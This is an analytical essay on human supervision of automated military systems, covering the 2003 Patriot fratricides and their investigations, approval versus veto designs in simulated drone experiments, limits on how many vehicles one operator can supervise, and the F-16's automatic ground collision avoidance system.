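The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Airline pilots also make this kind of mistake, called a mode error. The standby arrangement made it easy to commit here. An operator who sees a possible missile will naturally want his launchers ready, and ordinarily he readies them before deciding whether to fire. In this case, the order to ready the launchers was itself the decision to fire, because it allowed the system to engage anything it had classified as a ballistic missile without anyone having to name or examine the target.

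News reports of US Central Command's investigation describe the first step differently. According to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the investigation found that two batteries had misidentified the F/A-18 as an Iraqi missile. Hawley also described it this way in 2007 and wrote of a false track only later. The difference affects the remedy. If the batteries were tracking the aircraft, a working IFF exchange might have shown that it was friendly, but if they were tracking interference, an IFF query would have gone unanswered, which would have seemed to confirm that the track was a missile.

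### What the investigators found

From August 2003 to June 2004, Patriot's performance was reviewed by the Defense Science Board, the outside advisers who later urged the Pentagon to abandon the concept of levels of autonomy. In its public summary, the board called the system's missile defence a "substantial success" (Defense Science Board, 2005). Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage. The board counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

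The Army Research Laboratory began its own study in 2004 at the request of Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss. He described the operators' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people at Fort Bliss and watched crews train.

| | British inquiry | Defense Science Board | Army Research Laboratory |
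|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Faulty IFF on the Tornado, missing codes at the battery, criteria too broad | IFF performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises | Tests had revealed misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully fix the problem or warn crews |
| Training | Crew fully trained, but on generic threats and not on spotting false alarms | Operators trained to trust the software | Drills in place of judgement, and inexperienced people in key posts |
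| Trust | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system | Suited to heavy missile attacks, a poor match for Iraq | "Unwarranted" trust, which commanders and Army culture encouraged |
| Main remedies | IFF checks after take-off, better cockpit warnings, closer planning of airspace | Repair IFF, share the air picture, give operators more control | Redesign the operators' role and develop real expertise |

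All three thought that crews had learned to trust Patriot too much, but they differed over how much else had gone wrong. The British inquiry named eight contributory factors, and several, such as the aircraft's route and the instructions for flying without IFF, had little to do with the battery's crew. The laboratory traced the problem to designers who had automated whatever they could and left operators to handle the rest, much as Bainbridge had described in 1983. Some of the difference came from their remits. Vane had asked the laboratory for a study of human performance, whereas the British could fix their own aircraft but not Patriot.

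The British summary says that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, while FlightGlobal calls it newly trained. Both may be true. The Army's board of inquiry judged the training standard itself too low, and Hawley quotes its view that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

The Defense Science Board's most useful contribution is its comparison of coalition flights with enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. With some 60 Patriot batteries (US and allied) operating, they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even a tiny chance of error on each observation would have produced a few mistakes.

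US batteries made 11 engagements in the war, and two of them (18%) shot down friendly aircraft. Measured against 41,000 sorties, that is about one shootdown in 20,000. An operator who knew only the rate per sortie might reasonably trust the system, but the share of engagements matters more once the system is about to fire, and an operator who knew it would want to check every shot. Two cases are too few to give a stable rate, but a share anywhere near 18% greatly weakens the case for relying on a veto.

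The laboratory's diagnosis of automation bias describes the Army's training and culture well, but it is less convincing as an account of what the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did in the time they had. The crew had hardly any other evidence to weigh against the machine's label. Better judgement might have led them to wait for more, but waiting would have been dangerous if the target had really been a missile.

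### The dispute over the missed abort

The Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile that hit the F/A-18. It held that he had enough evidence after the launch to do so. Hawley thinks the reprimand was unwarranted and the reasoning "an obvious example of hindsight bias". Anyone who knows the track was false can pick out the signs of it, but the director would have had to notice them while the interceptor was in flight.

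He would also have had to realise that a missile had launched, since he had not meant to fire one, and then weigh the risk of destroying it. The coalition was worried about chemical warheads, and if the track had been a real enemy missile, an abort could have let a chemical warhead through.

Some evidence supports the board's view. Central Command found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, although its published summary did not explain how. At least some operators also knew that the system could display false missiles. The AI Incident Database reproduces a CBS report in which Robert Riggs, a journalist embedded with a Patriot battery, recalls operators wondering whether the missiles on their screens were real. That experience gives an operator a reason to doubt the next track, but no way to identify which tracks are false.

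Without the classified evidence, outsiders cannot judge how clear the signs were, and the board may have been right that the director could have aborted. Hawley still has the better argument about responsibility, because the Army trained its crews to trust the system and then gave them an arrangement in which an order to prepare was also an order to fire. He is less persuasive when he says that the crews did what they had learned to do, which is hard to reconcile with Central Command's finding unless training had come to differ from official procedure. The pilot's father, Dennis White, a former combat pilot, said, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible" (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

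Hawley is not neutral, because he had warned the Army 11 years earlier. After the war he gave his 1992 paper to the senior officer who had led the inquiry, and one of the inquiry's technical specialists told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". Hawley himself thinks researchers are good at predicting which kinds of error people will make with a system, but very weak at predicting when or how often.

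### "Positive human control"

Hawley says that air-defence systems such as Patriot had been required to have "positive human control" for roughly 20 years, but that nobody had clearly defined the term. He cites a 1987 law that required an "affirmative human decision", but that law covers strategic defences against missiles early in their flight, which is not Patriot's job. In his experience, the requirement for positive human control had little effect on how the Army developed or used its systems. Officials would say they had met it even if that meant "not much more than having a warm body at the system's control station".

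A person at the console satisfies a rule about where people sit. Hawley's objection is that it does not show whether they can tell a good engagement from a bad one, and he concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect "a de facto fully automated system". (Kahn and colleagues quote him as saying this of a "semi-automatic" system, which changes his point into one about approval.)

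*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) defines positive human control more strictly, as a firing decision that rests on conscious problem solving and not on uncritical agreement with the system's recommendation. Pressing a button is not enough to meet this standard, so both modes can fail it. Control by veto can also meet it, if the operator has examined the track and chosen to let the engagement go ahead.

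The definition is hard to enforce because an inspector cannot see whether someone is consciously solving problems, though Olson and Sarter's method of planting known errors would test this indirectly. By 2017, Hawley himself was no longer sure what an "adequately trained" supervisor of such a system would be.

### Army and Navy practice

Like Patriot, the Navy's Aegis system can either wait for an operator's approval before firing or fire unless an operator vetoes it. Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argue that the Army and Navy have used similar technology very differently. They say the Army leaned towards the system's decisions and the Navy towards human ones, and that this affected how far operators over-relied on automation.

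Their evidence about the Army is good, and includes the 2002 manual, the official criticism of training and the Defense Science Board's description of how crews operated. Their evidence about the Navy is thinner. They point out that several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, and they quote a training manual that warns crews that IFF equipment may malfunction. But that manual dates from 1991, three years after *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, so it cannot show what the Navy taught before then. The quoted passage also says that if time is short and no correct IFF reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", which is much the same assumption that the Patriot crew made when it shot down the Tornado.

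The Navy's training evidently changed after 1988. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports three conclusions the Navy drew from more than ten years of research: good decisions depend on situation awareness, which marginally skilled operators cannot develop however good their equipment; Aegis operators need practice in thinking beyond routine drills; and crews must train as teams. This supports the view that organisation matters, but also suggests that the Navy of 1988 lacked some of the strengths that Kahn and colleagues attribute to it.

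The two services also differed in ways that training does not explain. An Aegis cruiser has a whole combat centre, whereas Patriot engagements depended on what Hawley's 2007 report calls "two people inside a van". In 2003 those two might be cut off from everyone except a neighbouring battery. Kahn and colleagues also do not compare accident rates. One Navy shootdown and two Army ones, in different wars and against different threats, cannot show which approach is safer.

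Comparing the Army with itself over time is a better test. In 1984 its guidance ruled out automatic mode, but by 2002 it had made that mode the default on a later version of the same system. Policy did change how crews used the technology. But Patriot's main job had meanwhile shifted from aircraft to ballistic missiles, which leave much less time for approval. Organisation explains part of the difference between the services, but the CSET study doesn't separate its effect from those of mission, staffing and time pressure.

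After 2003 the Army planned a Fire Coordination Center for each Patriot battalion, modelled on the combat centre of the Navy's Aegis cruisers, which would take over firing decisions if it proved effective. The Army tested it in 2006 together with new software meant to correct the problems seen in Iraq. Hawley reports that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections, were "still all-too-frequent" in the test. The test unit's training had gone badly, so the result is weak evidence about the centre itself. It does suggest that a better arrangement of posts will not make up for a lack of skill in the crews.

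### What changed after 2003

The quickest change came from the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units. After the second shootdown it forbade them to engage anything without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This was the strictest form of approval, and Hawley says it effectively took Patriot "out of the fight", because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. Patriot units made no further launches in the war, but they also faced no more ballistic missiles, so nobody learned how much the rule would have weakened missile defence. In 2017 the Air Force still held the authority for any Patriot launch.

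Engineers later replaced the improvised use of standby with a dedicated control. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. It kept the second look that commanders had wanted but tied consent to a particular track rather than to the state of a launcher, so an operator could prepare to fire without approving a shot.

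The Army also added oversight to the chain of people who make firing decisions, and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. Instructors began teaching operators how to question the system's classification of a track. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted Patriot is not always right. He and Mares had warned, however, that training for the last war's surprises would not be enough, because the next surprises would be different.

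Training changed less than his team wanted. With the air defence school, they had built a demonstration course around deliberate practice, in which expert instructors lead crews through structured exercises and give feedback. The course went well, and units became able to acquire the extra training equipment. But the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. Meanwhile, the system kept getting harder to use. After one later test, J. Michael Gilmore, director of the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), concluded that Patriot now demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. DOT&E also found that the software version after the 2006 one performed better against some types of threat and worse against others.

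Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened its courses and had mostly just added to an old curriculum. Its personnel system still reassigned people before they became proficient at directing an air battle. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script and crews faced situations they had not been trained for.

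## Approval against veto in simulated drone operations

While the Army was investigating Patriot, air forces hoped that one person could supervise several drones, each with its own route, targets and deadlines. The choice between approval and veto matters more with several drones, because a drone that needs approval has to wait whenever its operator is busy with another one.

At the time, the largest drones needed several operators each. Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006), in *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, describe a NATO task group from seven countries that wanted fewer operators per vehicle, and mention a change from three operators for one vehicle to one operator for three. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, give the practical motives, which are that fewer operators cost less and need less training. They also quote a Pentagon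 roadmap for 2005 to 2030 that called for research into when a single pilot might control several aircraft at once.

Mary Cummings, a researcher at MIT, worked on this problem for much of the following decade. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell divide the control of a drone into three nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft flying, the next takes it along its route, and the outermost manages the mission, including its sensors and weapons. If an inner loop fails, so do the loops outside it, so an operator who flies one drone by hand has little attention left for the other drones. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that the innermost loop must be fully automatic before one person can control several drones. Designers still have to decide how much the computer should do in the other two loops.

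### How many drones one person can supervise

Researchers estimate fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can supervise at once, from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can operate without the operator's attention, and interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it.

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose that a drone can fly alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of an operator's attention. While it flies alone, the operator can attend to four others for 30 seconds each, so one operator can handle five drones.

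This operator has no time to spare. Five drones at 30 seconds each take up the whole 150-second cycle, so any message from headquarters or second look at a doubtful target makes a drone wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that an estimate of capacity has to include such waits, because they can cause the whole system to fail. The corrected formula adds them to the interaction time:

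fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 30 seconds of waiting, the same operator can supervise three drones instead of five. The correction counts every second of waiting as a second of the operator's time. That is reasonable when he spends the wait working out what a drone is doing, but too pessimistic when the drone is queuing behind another, because the formula has already counted the time he spends on the other drone.

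Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, distinguish three reasons a drone may wait: the operator is working on its problem, is still busy with another drone, or has not noticed that it needs attention. More automation can shorten the first two waits but does not reliably shorten the third.

The formula is also easy to misuse for a veto design. Suppose a drone needs 30 seconds of attention when the operator has to check and approve its next action, but only 10 seconds, for other matters, when he has a veto instead. The fan-out rises from 5 to 13, but judging whether an action is right takes as long as before. The operator could keep thirteen drones moving but could not check all their planned actions. To estimate how many drones a person can properly supervise with a veto, a designer has to include the checking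 time, even though the drones do not wait for it.

### The Ruff experiments

Heath Ruff and colleagues ran two of the first experiments to compare approval and veto for drones. In the first, which Ruff, Narayanan and Draper published in 2002, one person controlled up to four simulated drones in a target-finding task. The researchers compared manual control, approval (level 5 on the scale of automation) and veto (level 6), and varied the quality of the computer's advice.

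Porat and colleagues write that approval had clear performance advantages over both manual control and the veto, and according to Cummings and Mitchell it also gave operators the best situation awareness. These findings fit the idea that operators stay involved when they have to answer each proposal, while the computer saves them the work of producing it.

Ruff and a partly different team found no such advantage for approval in a second study, reported in 2004. Cummings and Mitchell, who summarise both studies, call the results for the veto mixed. The 2002 result therefore cannot support a general rule that approval is better, although failing to find a difference does not show that the designs are equally good, particularly if a study is small.

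Cummings and Mitchell think the design of the studies was part of the problem. Both studies set one level of automation for everything, without separating the control loops. A veto over a route change and a veto over an attack were therefore the same experimental condition, although they differ in how much there is to check and how serious a mistake would be. If approval helps with one task and hinders another, the overall result depends on the mix of tasks the experimenters chose.

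Separating the tasks may create a different problem. In a later experiment by Gloria Calhoun and colleagues, which Porat and colleagues review, the computer could help with two successive jobs, assigning sensor tasks to drones and planning their routes. People did better when both jobs had the same level of automation. When the levels differed, they had more trouble keeping track of which mode applied, a confusion that had also affected airline pilots. A system that requires approval for one step and allows only a veto over the next could cause the same confusion.

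### The simulated strike mission

Cummings and Mitchell held the two inner loops constant and varied only the outermost one. Their simulation, the Multi-Aerial Unmanned Vehicle Experiment (MAUVE), put one person in charge of four drones attacking enemy air defences. Boeing paid for the work, and Sheridan co-wrote the full report.

The drones took off with a valid plan for destroying 19 targets in 30 minutes. Each target had a short period for arming the weapon and another for firing it. In a real operation, friendly forces might be in the area at any other time. If nothing unexpected happened, every drone would reach its target 30 seconds early. But new targets and threats appeared, drones broke down, and headquarters changed its orders. The operator had to revise the routes while answering questions from commanders in a chat window.

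Twelve people took part, ten men and two women, aged 20 to 42. Some were students, others were officer cadets or serving military personnel. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes, and the best performer won $50. The experimenters assigned three people to each of four versions of the display:

| Version | Level | What the computer did | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | Listed deadlines and arrival times in a table | The operator |
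| Passive | 2 | Showed the same information as a coloured timeline | The operator |
| Active | 4 | Added warnings of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule | The operator |
| Super-active | 6 | Showed the timeline, then armed and fired when its conditions were met | The computer, unless the operator vetoed it |

In the super-active version, a box appeared beside a drone's timeline up to 30 seconds before the drone armed or fired. The box was yellow for arming and red for firing, and the operator could use it to cancel the action. Before firing, the computer checked that the drone was at its assigned target, had armed its weapon and was within the permitted time, but not whether headquarters still wanted the target destroyed.

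The operator was responsible for keeping track of which targets had been cancelled. From time to time headquarters cancelled a target by sending a red message to the chat window, with an alert sound. An operator who missed or forgot the message could destroy a target he had been told to spare.

Each participant completed two sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. In the busier session, the events came in groups of two or three within a minute. The simulation ran about four times faster than a real strike, which may have made the veto harder to use than in practice. But 30 seconds is not unusually short, since an operator has about 15 seconds to reject an engagement in Patriot's automatic mode, according to Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*.

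### What happened to the wrong targets

Operators destroyed eight cancelled targets, seven in the busy session and one in the quiet one, a statistically significant difference. The busy session offered more chances to make this mistake, nominally three per person against two, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

In the busy session, the veto group destroyed more wrong targets than the passive and active groups. Cummings and Mitchell suggest that its members had become complacent and let the computer arm and fire when they should have checked its actions against the latest orders. They conclude that a veto may be unsuitable where a wrong action has very serious consequences, as in releasing a weapon, even if it improves performance overall. They consider high automation more appropriate for reconnaissance.

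The warning is sensible, but the experiment gives it little support. Each version had only three operators, and there were only eight errors in total, so a lapse or two by one person could have changed the order of the groups. The test for a difference between versions gave a p-value of 0.878, so the data are consistent with the versions having no effect on this kind of error.

The manual group did worst of all, which also fits the explanation poorly. Its members had to fire every weapon themselves, so they could not have been leaving that to the computer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that these operators were overworked and had fallen into a fixed routine of scanning the display, or that the cancellation came too soon before the attack for them to react. Either could be true, but operators with a veto faced the same late cancellations. The report's executive summary mentions the veto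 group's wrong targets but not the manual group's.

The veto group also had the highest ratings for understanding the current situation, though not for anticipating what would happen next. Mitchell and colleagues think these operators had more time to watch the screens because they had less to do. It would be worrying if people could understand the situation best and still let the computer attack the wrong target.

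But the ratings may not measure what the operators knew. The published paper says the ratings came from questions in the chat window, but according to the full report, the researchers dropped those answers because they disagreed with an observer's ratings, and used the observer's ratings instead. An operator scored well on current awareness if his drones took few hits in dangerous areas and he did not lose track of them and leave them waiting at targets. In the other three groups, an operator could forget to fire and leave a drone circling, but in the veto group the computer fired for him. Part of that group's high rating may therefore reflect the computer firing on time rather than the operators' awareness.

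The veto also left operators with little attention to spare. They took about as long to answer the chat questions as the manual group did, and longer than the other two groups. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that they had to work harder mentally to keep up with events they were not directly involved in. If complacency were the explanation, one would expect them to have been less busy.

Operators in the veto group correctly stopped a drone from arming or firing 13 times. They used the veto box for only five of these times, and for the other eight they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign that the operators understood the problem and were not just clicking a box when a message came.

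It also suggests that the last half-minute is a poor time to rely on an operator to cancel an attack. An operator who changes the plan when the order arrives does not have to remember it later, and the cancellation holds even if he is busy when the drone reaches the target. A designer could make this easier by putting a cancel button in the message itself, or could have the computer hold fire on any target named in a new order until the operator has dealt with it. With the second arrangement, the drone would hold fire rather than attack if the operator missed the message.

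### Why the version with advice did worst

The active version, which was the closest to an approval design, had the lowest scores in the busy session. In the published paper, these scores were significantly lower than those of every other group, but in the full report they differed significantly only from the veto group's. Cummings and Mitchell contrast this result with the success of approval in Ruff's first study.

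It is not a fair test of approval, however. The active version was at level 4, where the computer makes a suggestion, but it only made suggestions about the schedule. It never proposed an attack for the operators to approve. They armed and fired by hand, as they did in the manual and passive versions.

Their trouble came from the computer's advice to move deadlines. The computer identified periods when several drones would need attention at once, highlighted them on the timeline and recommended moving a deadline, which required the operator to ask headquarters for a delay. A request was almost certain to succeed if made 15 minutes ahead but had no chance if made just before the deadline.

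People in this group asked for 27 delays on average in the busy session, compared with five in the manual group. They kept trying to get a particular delay when giving up the target would have been better. They also tried to smooth out the whole schedule when the next few minutes needed their attention. The computer's advice took into account only the immediate conflict, so accepting it could create another one later. Its predictions for 10 or 15 minutes ahead were much less reliable than those for the next five, but the display highlighted both in the same way. Under pressure, operators treated both as equally likely.

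These operators neglected the map while they worked on the timeline. Some flew drones through areas marked as dangerous on the map. Others tried to fire because the timeline showed an attack was due, and only then found that the drone was circling a different target.

The passive group had the same timeline without the predictions or advice. Its members neglected the map in the same way, but they asked for fewer delays, and in the busy session their scores were not significantly below the veto group's. Mitchell and colleagues think this version probably offered the best balance of drawbacks and performance. It kept the workload fairly low and tied with the active version for the fewest wrong targets, although its drones waited longer than those of the active and veto groups while the operator worked on their problems. With three people per group, this judgement is also tentative, but it suggests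 that designers have an option besides approval and veto. They can improve the operator's view of the situation and leave the action to him, at least when he has time for it.

### What operators did when they had too much to do

In the busy session, some operators could no longer keep up. One concentrated on two drones at a time, ignored the rest, and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes before he noticed, and missed six targets. Two cases prove little about which strategy is better, but they show that an overloaded operator can leave drones without orders.

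Under a veto system, a drone that the operator ignores attacks once its conditions are met, whereas under an approval system it would circle. In the earlier comparison of costs, the whole difference between the two systems came from actions that the operator never got to. MAUVE shows how such actions can arise even when the operator is trained and motivated and has only four drones to supervise.

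Drones in the experiment waited mostly because operators didn't notice that they needed attention. This accounted for 63% of the waiting time in the quiet session and 72% in the busy one. The share spent queuing behind another drone rose from 5% to 11%. Operators whose drones waited unnoticed for longer tended to have much lower scores (a correlation of -0.89), but the two measures overlap because a missed target both lowered the score and added 30 seconds of waiting.

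Mitchell and colleagues infer that one person can supervise only a limited number of vehicles, however autonomous the vehicles are, and that the limit depends on the task. Their inference is reasonable if the person has to understand what every vehicle is doing, but it does not follow if the person can safely leave some of them alone. Later work on groups of drones tried to make that possible.

### Redirecting missiles in flight

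Cummings had earlier studied a weapon that needed even less steering. Older Tomahawk cruise missiles followed a fixed course after launch. The Tactical Tomahawk could receive a new target during its flight, which might cover more than 1,000 miles, so someone had to watch the missiles in the air and decide which to divert when a more urgent target appeared.

In a simulation by Cummings and Guerlain, operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, with new targets arriving every two or four minutes. Cummings and colleagues report that, at both rates, performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. By this account, 16 was too many and the limit was somewhere above 12, although the review by Chen and colleagues gives 16 as the number operators could handle. Cummings and colleagues mention a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft in air traffic control studies,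 and warn that such figures do not apply to every military task.

The decline at both rates suggests that the number of missiles mattered apart from the number of decisions, probably because choosing a missile to divert means comparing the candidates. Each additional missile adds a position, fuel state and existing target to consider, even if new targets arrive no more often.

When a computer narrows the options, the operator may know too little to judge the choice. Cummings and Bruni showed military personnel two displays for assigning missiles to missions. One listed in detail what each missile could do and what each mission required, with some simple filtering. The other used graphics and a search algorithm that reduced the options. In the preliminary results, users thought that the lists caused too much work and that the graphics showed too little detail for them to understand the problem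 fully. Anyone who has to approve or veto a computer's choice faces the same difficulty, because a display that saves time by leaving out details may omit the ones that would show the choice to be wrong.

### Fifteen drones or three

Most of these experiments used people who did not operate drones for a living. Porat and colleagues instead studied experienced military operators in a laboratory that resembled a drone control room. They found that one operator could supervise up to 15 drones but control only three.

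"Supervise" here meant checking that the drones were working properly. Five reservists with four to seven years of experience began with five drones and a paper checklist. They could see data for only one drone at a time and had to compare 13 readings with the permitted values, which changed with the stage of flight. The cycle for checking a drone took five minutes. Finding the source of a fault took 13 minutes on average, and the operators said they could not imagine handling a sixth drone.

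The researchers then showed all the drones together and marked any reading outside its normal range. The cycle fell to two minutes, and operators typically noticed a fault within five seconds. They did equally well with ten drones. Next, the researchers grouped the readings into four categories and added drones gradually until each operator was watching 20.

The same five people used the versions in order, at least a month apart, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. But practice is unlikely to explain all of it, because the new display removed so much searching and memorising. Operators who had thought it impossible to supervise six drones were soon supervising ten. An apparent limit on human capacity can therefore be a limit of the display, and needs to be tested again whenever the display changes.

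The limit of three applied to managing the mission and the sensors, which requires judgement about what the sensors show. A warning light can flag an engine fault because engineers know the normal range of engine readings, but nobody can set such a range for whether the people beside a vehicle are combatants. An air force that used the figure of 15 to plan attacks would be applying a result about engine readings to a decision about targets.

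When operators reached the limit of three vehicles, Porat and colleagues compared one person with a team controlling the same number. Teams generally did better. One person did better when the tasks were similar or the drones were watching overlapping areas, because team members then had to spend effort coordinating. Handing over a drone or a target also takes time, and the person receiving it may lose track of the situation.

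How a team divides its work matters for the veto. If two people split the drones evenly, each has fewer announcements to check and more time for each one. Having both people watch all the drones is of doubtful benefit, since Skitka and colleagues found that pairs missed as many unannounced events as people working alone.

Other researchers questioned the search for a single ratio of drones to operators. Porat and colleagues quote Peter Hancock and colleagues, who called multiple-drone control an instance of "what design can do, not what design should do". John Senders replied that even modest improvements in design would let one person monitor several drones efficiently. He added that if a team works as one flexible system, the ratio becomes irrelevant. His reply is most convincing for surveillance. When each drone can attack, someone still has to be responsible for checking each attack,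 and a good average ratio doesn't help if one person has three to check at once.

### From several drones to a group that plans for itself

The fan-out formula assumes that an operator deals with the vehicles one at a time, which may not be necessary if the vehicles can divide the work among themselves. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues tested such a system in 2011 with funding from the Office of Naval Research. Its vehicles searched for moving targets, tracked them and attacked the hostile ones.

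The vehicles assigned tasks by a kind of auction:

1. Each vehicle works out which tasks would most improve its own plan.
2. It bids on those tasks, and the size of a bid is the improvement that the task would bring.
3. Neighbouring vehicles exchange bids, and the highest bidder keeps the task.
4. Vehicles that lost a task look for others, and the process repeats until no two claim the same one.

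With four vehicles and ten tasks, this took less than a second. The operator told the system which tasks mattered and where undiscovered targets might be hiding, which the software was bad at judging because it could plan only a short distance ahead. He did not assign vehicles. Human guidance improved the system's performance by up to 50%, but did not significantly improve it on tasks that needed fast and exact calculation.

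Cummings, How and colleagues call this a "human-on-the-loop" experiment, but the operator's role varied with the task. The vehicles handled refuelling on their own, and tracking was automatic under his supervision. Before an attack, he had to confirm that the target was hostile and approve the release of the weapon. If the vehicles lost contact with the ground station, they could carry on with their plans, except for attacks that still needed his approval. This is a more careful use of approval than in Ruff's studies, which applied one level to everything, because it requires the operator's decision only where a mistake would be hardest to undo.

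The NATO group had recommended much the same limit five years earlier. Draper and colleagues explain that drones need autonomy so that jamming or other interference does not stop a mission. Yet their example of a rule of engagement allows force only if a human operator authorises it, and an enemy could prevent that authorisation by jamming the link. They also advise against high levels of automation for command and control, because programmers fix an algorithm's rules in advance and cannot foresee every situation.

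A later NATO task group, HFM-170, continued this work through demonstrations in which member countries showed ways for operators to supervise several unmanned vehicles. Demonstrations can establish that an interface works with real equipment, but they seldom have different operators face the same mistakes with different designs, which is the comparison needed to judge approval against veto.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested the idea in the field. Its programme Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) developed software for groups of drones under one mission commander. In tests in Arizona in 2018 and 2019, the drones shared information, divided tasks and continued with the commander's plan after communications failed. The programme was designed to provide that ability, but a commander would be unable to veto anything while the link was down. The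 drones would therefore have to wait for the commander's approval on any decision the commander wanted to keep.

Another DARPA programme, OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), aimed to give small infantry units swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots for use in cities. Its last field exercise was at Fort Campbell in 2021. Adams, Hamell and Walker studied one team's commander there for *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) and concluded that a single human can. His estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but he still completed the missions.

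A hundred robots is far more than the fan-out formula would allow for vehicles that each need regular attention. The commander managed them by giving orders to groups. He did not check each robot's next action, which nobody could do for a hundred robots with a veto period of 30 seconds. The exercise did not involve live weapons. Its completed missions show that one person can direct a swarm of that size, but not whether he could stop one robot from attacking the wrong target. To test that, the experimenters would have to give some robots wrong targets, as in MAUVE with its cancelled targets, and count how many the commander caught.

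## Fighter aircraft that can take control from the pilot

Fitts and colleagues recommended in 1951 that machines monitor people instead of the reverse. Many of the US Air Force's F-16 fighters now carry a system that does this, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS). While the pilot flies, Auto-GCAS checks whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it takes over the controls, pulls up and returns control to the pilot.

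Auto-GCAS is meant to prevent accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be busy with another task, disoriented, or unconscious from a hard turn. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to such crashes.

### Why a warning was not enough

Ground-proximity warnings had sharply reduced this kind of accident among airliners, but they were less effective in fighters. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2005–06 Pentagon study that found the accident rate had not changed despite many warning systems. Pilots tended to switch off warnings that gave false alarms. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and a disoriented one may make the wrong manoeuvre.

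Timing was also a problem. In 1997 an American and Swedish team ran flight tests to find out how early an automatic recovery could begin without pilots considering it a nuisance. Pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The engineers concluded that a recovery could begin at most 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would still clear the ground.

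Earlier work had shown that even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to react to a warning and reliably begin a proper recovery. A warning that keeps to the 1.5-second limit therefore comes at least half a second too late. At 500 knots, an aircraft travels about 130 metres in that half-second. Niedober and colleagues conclude that a nuisance-free warning system is impossible and that the recovery has to be automatic.

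This claim is a little too strong. The limit was based on how long pilots waited before pulling up, and a pilot might accept a symbol on a display much earlier than he would accept the aircraft pulling up by itself. But an early symbol would not help an unconscious pilot.

### From prediction to handback

*Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an account by an Aviation Week writer who flew in the prototype, adds detail to the steps that Niedober and colleagues describe:

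1. The navigation system places the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. The computer predicts the flight path. The prototype's computer simulated an F-16 rolling upright and pulling up from its current speed and attitude, allowing for fuel, the weight and drag of weapons, and processing delays.
3. The computer compares the predicted path with a profile of the nearby ground.
4. It waits for as long as a hard recovery would still clear the ground.
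5. At the last moment, it rolls the aircraft until the wings are level and pulls up at 5 g, which presses the pilot into his seat with five times his weight.
6. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the system returns control. In the prototype, a voice announced, "You got it!"

The computer has to start pulling up slightly before the last moment because the map, the navigation and the prediction all contain errors. The designers had to fit the allowances for all these errors within 1.5 seconds. A less accurate map would need a larger allowance, and the system would then pull up while pilots still felt safe.

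*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the three design rules in order of priority: do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, do not impede the mission, and avoid a collision. Because avoiding a collision comes third, designers give up some protection where the rules conflict, to avoid interrupting pilots who are in no danger. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the accidents of this kind in the historical record.

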